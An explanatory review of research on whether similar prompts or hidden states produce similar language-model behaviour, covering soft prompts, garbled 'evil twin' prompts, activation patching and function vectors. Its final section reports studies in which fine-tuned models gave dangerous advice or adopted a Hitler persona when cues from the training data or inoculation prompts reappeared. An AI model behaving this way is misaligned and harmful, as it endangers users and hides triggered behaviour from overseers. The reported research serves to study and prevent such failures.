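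The design has other weaknesses. The correlations come from two models that are tiny by current standards, and Kervadec and colleagues report more overlap between kinds of prompt in the larger one, so the gap may narrow further with scale. Each template's active neurons summarise its behaviour over many subjects, so they don't show what happened for any single fact. A correlation also tends to be weak when one of the measures hardly varies, as would happen here if every human template were about equally far from every AutoPrompt template. Finally, the correlations were calculated separately for each combination of kinds. If prompts of different kinds are both less similar and less often in agreement than prompts of the same kind, similarity would partly predict agreement once all the pairs are pooled.

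The published pseudo-code also doesn't exclude pairing a template with itself. Such a pair scores perfectly on every measure, so if the actual analysis kept these pairs, the correlations within each kind are somewhat too high.

### Soft prompts placed next to unrelated text

OptiPrompt's vectors ended up far from human wording, but a soft prompt need not. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts that did one task while lying next to the text of another. They minimised

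task loss + γ‖p − e‖²/L

where p is the soft prompt, e is the sequence of input embeddings of a chosen target text, L is the number of tokens in that text and γ sets how strongly the target attracts the prompt. They used γ = 0.01 for most experiments. Afterwards they read each vector of the soft prompt as the token with which it had the highest inner product, and compared the resulting words with the target.

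The experiments tested GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, on five text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the soft prompts spelled out the target almost perfectly, with a word-overlap score of at least 94%, and were at most about 2% less accurate than unconstrained soft prompts. One soft prompt read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, but with it GPT-2 sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Another read as a line of C++ code, and with it GPT-2 rated film reviews on a five-point scale about as well as with an unconstrained prompt.

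Khashabi and colleagues wrote correct task descriptions and found that soft prompts close to them worked no better than soft prompts close to irrelevant text. Performance dropped by about 1.5% on average in both cases. Larger models made it easier to keep a prompt close to a chosen text without losing much performance. On film reviews, the drop was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Keeping the prompt close became hard only when the chosen text was about four tokens long.

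"Next to" is a loose relation here, because vectors that map to the same token can be far apart. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (1, 0.9) and (5, −3) both have their highest inner product with (1, 0), so both map to that token. The penalty in the loss discourages large distances but doesn't forbid them. The experiment shows that prompts for many different tasks can map to the same text, so the nearest words reveal little about what a soft prompt does. However, it took gradient descent to find those prompts, and a random vector in the same neighbourhood might well behave like the text itself.

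### Garbled prompts that act like readable ones

Prompts made of real tokens are a fairer comparison with what people type. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions, generated 100 replies to each with the model Vicuna-7B, and searched for another prompt that would make those replies as probable as possible. They measured how differently two prompts behave by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

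d(p*‖p) = average of log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)

over replies generated from the original prompt p*. A reply that is twice as probable under p* as under p contributes log 2, or 0.69, and the divergence is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability.

For comparison, Melamed and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess each instruction from the replies. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a string of word fragments, ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. When the search started from GPT-4's guess, its result had a lower divergence than the guess for 92 of the 100 instructions. When it started from arbitrary tokens, its result had a lower divergence about as often as a higher one. They call these garbled strings "evil twins".

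A fluent paraphrase behaves less like the original prompt than a string of gibberish does, partly because the divergence is added up over every word of the reply. A command to describe something and a question about its causes invite different opening sentences, and these add a lot to the divergence even if both replies go on to give the same facts about collapsing gas clouds. The measure therefore captures how a reply is phrased as well as which knowledge it contains, so this result does not necessarily reverse the similarity rule.

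The garbled prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave them the 100 strings from Vicuna and had GPT-4 grade whether each reply answered the original instruction. GPT-4 gave the top grade to 75 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These models have their own embedding tables, so coincidental distances in Vicuna's table probably don't explain the success. The strings must contain something that models trained on similar text respond to similarly.

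In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. They found 208. In 73% of these prompts, they could delete at least one token without changing the continuation, but it was almost never the last token. The last token usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation, whereas most neighbouring tokens elsewhere in the prompt never occur together in the training data.

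Next they tried replacing each remaining token with 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, and half had 15 or fewer. Some tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others were keywords with a few substitutes of related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". In one prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada", much as it would in a normal sentence.

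The two studies disagree about how many tokens in a garbled prompt matter. Melamed and colleagues rejected the idea that a few meaningful tokens produce the effect while the rest are noise. When they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, the garbled prompts were generally disrupted more than the originals. Rakotonirina and colleagues found many harmless replacements, but they tried thousands of real tokens at each position, and a placeholder may be an unusually bad substitute. They also checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed the same. A replacement can shift every probability, and so raise the divergence, without changing which continuation is most likely. Both sets of results can be right, because the garbled prompts contain interpretable keywords but the prompts' exact effect on the probabilities still depends on nearly every token.

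The strongest reason to think the twins are "not that evil" comes from the ordinary prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. The remaining text often read like a telegram and, like the twins, had fillers, keywords and an indispensable last token. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion using a different kind of garbled text, which models interpret by filtering out noise and inferring a context from the remaining words. These findings seem to conflict with Kervadec and colleagues' suggestion that unnatural prompts have their own pathways. However, prompts may respond similarly to deletions and still activate different neurons, and nobody has measured both on the same prompts.

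How well similarity predicts the output depends heavily on which token changes. Swapping a filler for an unrelated token can leave the output unchanged, while swapping a keyword preserves it only if the new token is close in meaning, and almost any change to the last token ruins it. Cosine similarity computed over the whole prompt averages these cases together, which may partly explain why it predicts so little about the model's answers when comparing human and AutoPrompt templates.

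### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Kervadec and colleagues' full comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026, but several studies of newer models test parts of it.

The largest study is *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026). Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues wanted to shorten benchmarks by dropping questions close to others, and checked whether close questions are interchangeable. They used the results of 66 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, on four benchmarks of science questions, mathematics problems and instructions. They measured closeness with sentence embeddings from six separate models.

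For each pair of questions, the researchers counted how many models solved both or failed both. They then subtracted the agreement expected from the questions' difficulty alone. For example, if 60% of models solve one question and 50% solve the other, and the results are independent, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%. The correlation between the closeness of the questions' embeddings and the remaining agreement was between −0.04 and 0.23, depending on the benchmark and the embedding model.

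Even this weak relationship seems to come from subject matter. When Kjorvezir and colleagues compared each question's close neighbour with a random question of the same category and difficulty, the neighbour had no real advantage:

| Benchmark | Agreement with a close neighbour | Agreement with a matched random question |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 64.2% | 64.0% |
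| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Benchmark questions are seldom paraphrases of each other, and two neighbours usually have different correct answers, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of rewording a question. It is relevant to the popular idea that a model's knowledge lies in regions, which implies that a model that can answer one question has an above-average chance of answering its neighbours. Knowing that two questions are both about physics and equally hard is just as informative as knowing that they are neighbours.

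*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested rewordings in a smaller experiment, which collected 20 responses per prompt from 42 models for 30 open-ended queries and their paraphrases. Similarity, measured with a separate embedding model, averaged 0.821 between two responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to a prompt and to its paraphrase. So rewording changed the responses only slightly more than asking again did, which fits the finding that closeness is a fair guide among human-written prompts. However, an embedding model would rate responses on the same topic as similar anyway, and they may still differ on particular facts.

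Prompts can also differ greatly in form while asking for the same thing. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of examples pairing countries with their capitals both lead a model to answer "Cairo" for Egypt. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that Llama models use for each kind of prompt. Using a form of activation patching, they inserted each head's average output on prompts that worked into a run with an uninformative prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The 20 heads with the largest effects for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B.

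Sharing four heads out of 20 is low for two prompts that ask for the same thing, but it is far above chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. So the two prompt forms use partly overlapping mechanisms. This result comes from an intervention, unlike Kervadec and colleagues' neuron counts, so these heads can affect the answer. It also extends the older finding to pairs of natural-language prompts, so a model can reach the same answer by partly different mechanisms without any gibberish in the prompt.

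### Choosing examples by similarity

The best practical evidence that similarity matters comes from choosing the worked examples placed before a question. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) chose these examples by using RoBERTa sentence embeddings to compare the question with a large pool of solved ones. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-3 gave the exact answer 46.0% of the time with the ten closest examples and 31.0% with the ten farthest.

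The advantage held up on the full test set. GPT-3 scored 28.6% with 64 random examples and 41.6% with the 64 closest, chosen using a RoBERTa model further trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. A larger pool of examples to choose from also helped, as expected if closeness matters. But the choice of embedding model could undo the benefit. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 59.2% with random examples, 62.4% with examples chosen using the specially trained RoBERTa, and 57.5% with examples chosen using the ordinary version.

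These gains are large enough to matter to anyone writing prompts, but they may have little to do with where GPT-3 stores its knowledge, because a nearby example can contain the answer. With random examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the wrong answer when asked which garden the Mughal Gardens in Delhi are modelled on. It answered correctly with the closest examples, which included a question about the same gardens whose answer mentioned the Persian style of architecture.

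Liu and colleagues' own baseline suggests how often the closest example already contains the answer. Copying the answer of the closest solved question, without using GPT-3, was right 24.0% of the time on Natural Questions. Similar examples chosen with the same ordinary RoBERTa raised GPT-3's score by 11.4 points, so copied answers could in principle account for the whole gain. On TriviaQA, copying was right 26.2% of the time, yet the examples chosen with that RoBERTa lowered GPT-3's score, perhaps because GPT-3 could already answer most of the questions that copying got right.

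The film-review task gives stronger evidence that similarity helps. Choosing examples by similarity raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.0%. The examples can't have simply revealed the answers, because copying the majority label of the closest ones was only 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing. The gain is modest, since accuracy with random examples had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws.

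Examples can also help by showing what sort of answer a question calls for. With random examples, GPT-3 answered "Where did the Dewey decimal system come from?" with the name of a library. When given the closest examples, which asked where other things came from and had some people's names as answers, it answered "Melvil Dewey". Melamed and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues that is consistent with this. Replacing the labels of worked examples with random ones did little harm, so the examples must have helped in some way other than by providing correct answers.

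In all these cases, the similar examples change the text the model reads, and GPT-3's attention heads can copy a name or a format from that text. To show that closeness also helps a model recall facts from its weights, researchers would have to remove every example that contains or hints at the answer, keep the format of the rest the same, and test whether the closest examples still help more than random ones.

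## How a prompt changes the geometry of hidden states

The experiments on input similarity compared prompts that differed in several ways at once. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) isolated the effect of the instruction by keeping each short story the same and changing only the question about it. They asked a model "What topic is this text about?" and, in a separate run, "What emotion does this text express?" Then they looked for a single mathematical rule that turns the hidden states from the topic question into those from the emotion question for every story. Finding one would mean that changing the question affects hidden states in a regular way, whatever the story is about.

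### The same stories under two questions

Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B), with three datasets for each group. The story dataset has 30 stories for every combination of eight emotions and eight topics, or 1,920 in all. For each story and question, they recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token after every layer. Every OPT-2.7B prompt ends in "Answer:", so the last token is the same for both questions.

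They measured the size of the change as

‖X_B − X_A‖² / ‖X_A‖²

where X_A and X_B contain one hidden state per row for questions A and B, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The result was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in early layers and grew almost steadily to between 10⁻¹ and 1 at the top. After taking square roots, this means that a typical hidden state moves by 1% to 10% of its length in early layers and by roughly 30% to 100% in the last ones.

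The size of the movement does not reliably predict whether the answer changes. Of the six kinds of question pair, pairs such as "Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?" produced the smallest movement, although a sad story needs opposite answers to the two questions. Pairs that started with an irrelevant question, such as "What is the capital of France?", produced the largest movement.

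The question also affects which stories end up close to each other. To measure this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte computed the distance between the hidden states of every pair of stories and checked whether stories with the same emotion were closer together. They also used the silhouette score,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a story's average distance to the other stories with its emotion, and b is its average distance to the stories of the nearest other emotion. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Across models and datasets, both measures showed clearer groups for the property that the question asked about, especially in the top layers.

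### Five maps from one question to the other

The candidate rules are five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before:

| Map | Formula | Effect on the cloud of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Moves every state by the same vector |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Also turns or reflects the cloud and changes its overall size |
| Rotation with axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretches or shrinks each coordinate by its own factor after the rotation |
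| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Stretches along any direction and mixes coordinates freely |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Can also bend the cloud |

Here x is a hidden state written as a row, and a and b are the average states under questions A and B, except that for translation b is the difference between the two averages. Q is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles, c is a positive number, D is a diagonal matrix, M is any matrix and g is a small neural network.

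Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the stories, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every story had served as a test case. They calculated the share of the change that a map explains as

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

and credited each map with whatever it added to the share of the simpler one before it. For example, if the total squared change is 100, translation leaves an error of 40 and rotation with uniform scaling leaves 30, then translation explains 60% and rotation adds 10%.

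Translation explained the largest share in all six kinds of question pair. Affine maps added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. In early layers, translation explained less in OPT-2.7B than in Llama and Qwen. Overall, a new question changes the last token's hidden state in mostly the same way for every story.

But translation cannot explain why the stories regroup, because moving every point by the same vector leaves the distances between them unchanged. Suppose that the first coordinate of a hidden state encodes the topic and the second encodes the emotion. Under the topic question, a happy story about work is at (4, 1), an angry story about work at (4, −1), a happy story about travel at (−4, 1) and an angry story about travel at (−4, −1). The happy work story is 2 away from the angry work story and 8 away from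 the happy travel story. Adding (10, 10) to all four states changes neither distance. Dividing the first coordinate by 4 and multiplying the second by 4 moves the two happy stories to (1, 4) and (−1, 4), which are 2 apart. The angry work story moves to (1, −4), which is 8 away from the happy work story.

Rotation with uniform scaling doesn't help either, since it leaves the order of the distances unchanged. Axis scaling brought the grouping somewhat closer to the one under question B. The affine map nearly recovered that grouping, and the nonlinear map added a smaller improvement. Axis scaling can only stretch along the coordinates of the residual stream. A direction that encodes emotion is unlikely to coincide with one of those coordinates, which may be why reproducing the model's actual changes required a map that could mix coordinates freely.

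The affine result depends on the held-out test, because a perfect match on the stories used for fitting would be weak evidence. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted M on about 1,500 stories, and for Llama-3-8B it has nearly 17 million entries. They describe the nonlinear share as a lower bound, because a larger network might explain more.

### What a patch at one layer and one token can show

Even if the mapping fits well, the model may not use mapped states the way it uses real ones. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model with question A, replaced the hidden state at the last prompt token after one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they patched in the real hidden state from question B.

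Some of their published examples show what each map contributes. Given a photograph and the question "What is the capital of France?", LLaVA-OneVision answered "Paris". After translation towards "How many people are in this image?", it answered "two" for image after image, so translation had changed the kind of answer without making it depend on the picture. After rotation with uniform scaling, the answers varied with the image, and in five of seven examples they matched the answer from patching in the question-B state. When the original question was "Are there people in this image?", translation alone changed several answers from "yes" to counts such as "four" or "five". Averaged over models and datasets, more flexible maps generally brought the answers closer to those for question B, as judged by a keyword search.

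A successful patch shows that one vector at one position can redirect the rest of the computation, but not that the vector contains the whole answer. All earlier positions still have the hidden states from question A, and attention heads in later layers can still read the story or picture from them. For the same reason, patching in the actual question-B state differs from asking question B. The result of that patch is an upper limit on what any fitted map could achieve at that layer.

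A weak effect is harder to interpret, because a prompt may work through several layers together. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested this in OLMo-2 models. They took the hidden state at the final token of an instruction (for example, to say whether an animal can fly) and patched it into a filler token in front of a bare query. Patching two layers at once often helped the correct answer far more than the sum of the two patches' separate effects. For the flying task in the 1B model, the best combinations included layers 3 and 7, each of which did much less alone.

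Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same extra effect in the logits, so it probably doesn't come only from their main measure, the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank. That measure rises by only 0.1 when the answer moves from tenth place to fifth, but by 0.5 when it moves from second to first. A likely reason for the extra effect is that the query's tokens read from the filler token at many layers. A patch at layer 3 supplies the instruction to the next few layers, and a patch at layer 7 to the later ones. Single-layer patches may therefore underestimate how much a prompt's hidden states matter.

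If the hidden-state-similarity claim is right, rewordings of a prompt should converge on similar hidden states, and both studies also tested this. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps to three paraphrases of the emotion question and used them to predict the hidden states for the original wording. In Llama-3-8B, these maps did nearly as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, maps fitted to paraphrases of a question about artistic style came close only in deeper layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that 200 rewordings of each instruction clustered by task, but they analyzed the hidden states along the directions that best separate the labelled groups, which makes any clusters look cleaner.

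These results support the hidden-state-similarity claim for instructions, but less directly for stored knowledge. The emotion of a story or the number of people in a photograph is a property of the input, so the prompt only has to select information the input already contains. Recalling a fact from the weights requires more than selection, and other patching experiments test this recall directly.

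### Well-separated groups and wrong answers

If a prompt works by arranging hidden states into useful groups, better groups should lead to better answers. *The Geometry of Prompting* tested this on 1,000 sentences, each labelled with one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents. It compared instructions, worked examples and soft prompts in models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

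The study used manifold capacity to measure the quality of the groups. All the hidden states for sentences with one label, such as "Joy", form a cloud, called a manifold. Capacity is roughly the number of such clouds per dimension that a linear classifier could tell apart. It is higher when the clouds are small, extend in few directions and are arranged in a way that makes them easier to separate. Because capacity reflects what the best possible linear classifier could do, it can be high even when the model itself gives wrong answers.

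For sentiment, an instruction gave higher accuracy than prompts with up to five examples, but lower accuracy than prompts with more examples. Yet even a couple of examples produced a higher capacity at the last token than the instruction did. Accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% across different sets of five examples, while capacity in the final layer barely changed. Even in the least accurate runs, the hidden states separated the sentiments better than they did with the instruction.

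*The Geometry of Prompting* explains that the unembedding matrix may not use the directions that separate the groups. Suppose joyful sentences have the hidden state (1, 0) and sad ones (−1, 0). A classifier that uses the first coordinate would classify every sentence correctly. But if the unembedding vectors for "Joy" and "Sadness" differ only in their second coordinate, the model scores the two words equally for every sentence.

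The three methods also worked at different depths. The researchers averaged the hidden states over the sentence's tokens to see the methods' effect before the last token. Worked examples raised the capacity of these averages in early and middle layers, even when their labels were shuffled or they were for another classification task. Instructions had little effect there and worked mainly at the last token. Soft prompts mostly changed the later layers. They produced higher accuracy than worked examples despite lower capacity at the last token.

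Two prompts can thus lead to similar performance with quite different geometry, or the reverse. This is consistent with the claim that nearby hidden states lead to similar outputs, because capacity doesn't measure where the clouds are. Rotating all the clouds together would leave capacity unchanged but would change how the model processes them. The study does, however, rule out using well-formed groups alone as evidence that a prompt will work.

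### Relevant prompts and linear probes

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, expected relevant prompts to make information about a task easier to extract. They placed 25 prompts around texts from eight datasets. Twenty prompts concerned toxicity, sentiment, topic or the logical relation between sentences, and five were lists of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?" They trained linear probes on sentence embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, mostly made by averaging the hidden states of all tokens.

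The prompt's relevance made no consistent difference. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT's embeddings generally improved with any prompt, including random words, while GPT-2's got worse. Only BERT did significantly better with relevant prompts than with random ones on those two datasets, and this advantage disappeared when the task was to identify a topic.

At first sight, this contradicts Cheng and Kriegeskorte, who found that a question consistently brings out the groups it asks about. But they measured distances between hidden states, and a newly trained probe can ignore distances. In the example with four stories, a probe that reads the sign of the second coordinate identifies the emotion perfectly both before and after the stretching. The same holds for any affine change. If the new state is xM + b, then a probe with direction w computes

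w·(xM + b) = x·(Mw) + w·b

so a probe on the old states could do the same with the direction Mw and a different constant. An affine map can make a feature more prominent, but it can't make linearly available any information that wasn't linearly available before. If prompts act mostly through affine changes, large shifts in geometry are compatible with little or no gain for a probe.

One of Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's controls illustrates this for translation. They embedded each comment and the instruction separately and averaged the two embeddings, which shifts all the comments by the same vector and shrinks the distances between them by the same factor. With BERT's last layer, the probe scored between 60.47 and 60.49 whatever the prompt.

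The position of the hidden states also matters. Averaging over all tokens gives little weight to the last one, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte examined. *The Geometry of Prompting* also found that instructions changed the averaged states of a sentence little, so these two studies largely agree. They could still disagree about the last token of a modern model, because BERT, RoBERTa and the version of GPT-2 in the experiment are small, had no instruction training, and may make little use of instructions.

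### Do instructions and examples give the same function vector?

These comparisons all describe sets of hidden states. A function vector is instead a single vector meant to capture a whole task, such as naming a country's capital, and researchers can add it to the residual stream. Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2024 for prompts made of worked examples. They identified the important attention heads with the same patching test that Davidson and colleagues later used, and made the prompts uninformative by shuffling the answers in the examples.

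The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on prompts for that task. If adding this vector to the residual stream makes a model respond to "Egypt" alone with "Cairo", the vector encodes the task of naming capitals. It doesn't encode any particular capital, because it averages over prompts about many countries.

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions. Instead of shuffled examples, they used uninformative text, such as Wikipedia passages about as long and as probable as the instruction. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. Instructions, like examples, therefore produce a compact signal that works outside the original prompt.

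However, the two kinds of prompt produced different vectors. Their top heads overlapped little, and adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. Some of that gain may come from making a larger change to the hidden states, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to compute their average outputs. Accuracy fell in both directions, but mostly by less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from examples. The heads that matter for instructions thus seem to play a minor part in processing examples, and the heads that matter for examples seem to play a smaller part in processing instructions.

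In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more in common between instructions and examples. They multiplied each attention head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it favours. For some heads, these words name the task rather than the answer. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favours "cities" after both "The capital city of Japan is" and a list of countries with their capitals. When the task is to name a product's manufacturer, it favours words like "companies". On average, 73% of these "lexical task heads" were the same for instructions and examples.

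Davidson and colleagues kept the 20 heads with the largest causal effects across all tasks, whereas Yang and colleagues chose heads separately for each task. In the second study, a head qualified if just one of its top ten words matched in at least 10% of prompts, so it could qualify while contributing little to the answer. But a patching experiment showed that the heads matter as a group. Inserting their average outputs into bare queries raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the averages came from instructions or examples. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect. The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

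The strength of this shared signal may explain why equivalent prompts differ so much in accuracy, by a factor of four for some ways of asking for antonyms. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a model may name the film *The Blues Brothers*, in which the car appears, instead of Dodge. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to a task signal too weak to overcome free association. The lexical task heads produced longer output vectors on prompts that the model answered correctly, a difference that cosine similarity would miss because it ignores length. Strengthening the signal fixed some of the failed prompts, so the link between signal strength and accuracy is partly causal.

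### When nearby hidden states go with similar behaviour

The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues described in 2024 are the most direct evidence that a whole neighbourhood of hidden states can produce nearly the same output. To locate the boundaries between regions, they measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where A and B are the hidden states of two prompts, α goes from 0 to 1, and F runs the remaining layers on the first prompt with the inserted state. A boundary appears as a sudden jump in d.

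In 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books, the typical jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights showed an almost straight line instead of a jump. Models therefore learn these regions, although Janiak and colleagues reported Gemma as a notable exception. The regions describe only how later layers react to an early disturbance at the last token.

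For single words, similarity in hidden states is also weakly correlated with similarity in behaviour. *From Associations to Activations* compared the two kinds of similarity for 5,000 common nouns in eight models. In a forced-choice task, the model picked the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. Each cue had 313 lists, which together included each of the other nouns once. In a free-association task, the model produced five words for each cue, 126 times. Two cues were behaviourally similar if the model gave similar sets of responses to them.

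The researchers then correlated behavioural similarity with the cosine similarity of the words' hidden states, after subtracting the average state to remove the component shared by all words. Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the states, the correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association, or about 18% and 3% of the variation. In forced choice the model judges similarity, so the task is close to a direct reading of the geometry. Free association is closer to ordinary text generation, but its weaker correlation may also reflect sparse data, because open-ended responses overlap less between cues.

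Hidden-state similarities averaged across the other seven models correlated at 0.74 with the target model's own, so much of the geometry is common to models trained on similar text. The researchers also predicted hidden-state similarity for new words from the other models and two older language systems. Adding the target model's own behaviour to these predictors raised the explained variation only from 56.9% to 58.7%. The study is correlational and doesn't test whether moving a word's hidden state would change the associations.

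Hidden states can also be close for reasons that have little to do with the next word. Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) found in *What's in a prompt?* that the hidden states of 10- to 100-token excerpts from different novels form separate groups in deep layers, regardless of which token the model predicts next. Books by the same author overlapped much more than books by different authors, which suggests that the groups partly reflect style.

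Hidden states also lie close together for different reasons in different models. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divided the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into many local regions, using 100 million hidden states to fit each division. Gemma's regions mostly grouped states by token type, while Llama's were broader and grouped them more by meaning. The nearest neighbours of a prompt's hidden state may therefore share the prompt's subject in Llama but only its last word in Gemma.

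## Which prompts bring back behaviour learned in fine-tuning

Without knowing where a model learned a piece of knowledge, it is hard to judge which prompts are close to it. Nobody knows this for an ordinary fact, because "Paris is the capital of France" may appear in thousands of different training texts. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, allows a cleaner test. Researchers can put the same instruction before each training example, so they know the context in which the model learned the new behaviour. They can then vary the instruction's words, meaning and form to see which versions bring the behaviour back. They can also give these prompts to the original model to check whether it would have produced the behaviour without fine-tuning.

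Most of these experiments concern harmful behaviour. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that a model develops after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as code with hidden security flaws. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and found that such a model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then remove the instruction before anyone uses the model. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

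The harmful behaviour can still return when a prompt contains cues from the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Conditional misalignment*) call this effect conditional misalignment. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, one fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip. A question about making quick money produced misaligned answers 4.3% of the time if it mentioned the maritime industry, and never otherwise. These results fit the popular idea that prompts work by similarity, since a related topic was enough to bring back some of the behaviour.

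### Near copies and paraphrases

Small changes in wording gave less clear results. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. When a question asked for that format, models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time.

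In one version of the experiment, the inoculation prompt was a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's message) that told the model to answer personal questions with a response that "a well-known 20th-century person might have given". After training, the models gave their name as Hitler 90% of the time with this prompt, but never without a system prompt. The rate was also high with slight paraphrases that kept the meaning, and still substantial with a looser rewording, "answer in the manner of a notable figure from the 20th century". But the persona did not appear when the researchers deleted only "well-known" or only "20th-century" from the original prompt.

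Based on shared words, we would expect the opposite. The original prompt has 16 different words, counting hyphenated words as two. Deleting "well-known" leaves 14 of them, an overlap of 14/16, or 0.88. The looser rewording and the original share only 5 of the 26 different words that appear in either, an overlap of 0.19. Meaning may explain the result better. Without "well-known", the instruction also covers obscure people, such as a 1950s shopkeeper, and without "20th-century" it also covers earlier figures, such as Napoleon. The paraphrases keep both restrictions, which together point much more strongly to Hitler.

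However, the name question doesn't capture everything the models learned. Some system prompts that failed to bring back the name still raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions, from 2% with no system prompt to as much as 13%.

### Shared words with the opposite meaning

Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with a different inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and excluded one in which inoculation had failed. For this inoculation prompt, a test prompt's meaning poorly predicted whether it would bring back the persona. The original prompt did so nearly 100% of the time, but the persona also appeared at substantial rates with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite, and with prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Results also varied greatly between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!",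 some models never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time.

In models trained on the same data without inoculation, "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate from 31% to 69%, so its effect on inoculated models need not come from any resemblance to the inoculation prompt. The inoculation prompt lowered the rate to zero in the models trained without inoculation, so its ability to bring back the persona in inoculated models must come from inoculation.

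*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues) offers a likely reason why unexpected prompts bring back unwanted behaviour. If every training example has the same inoculation prompt, the data don't determine what should activate the behaviour. The model could learn to respond to the whole instruction, a few of its words, or its general form.

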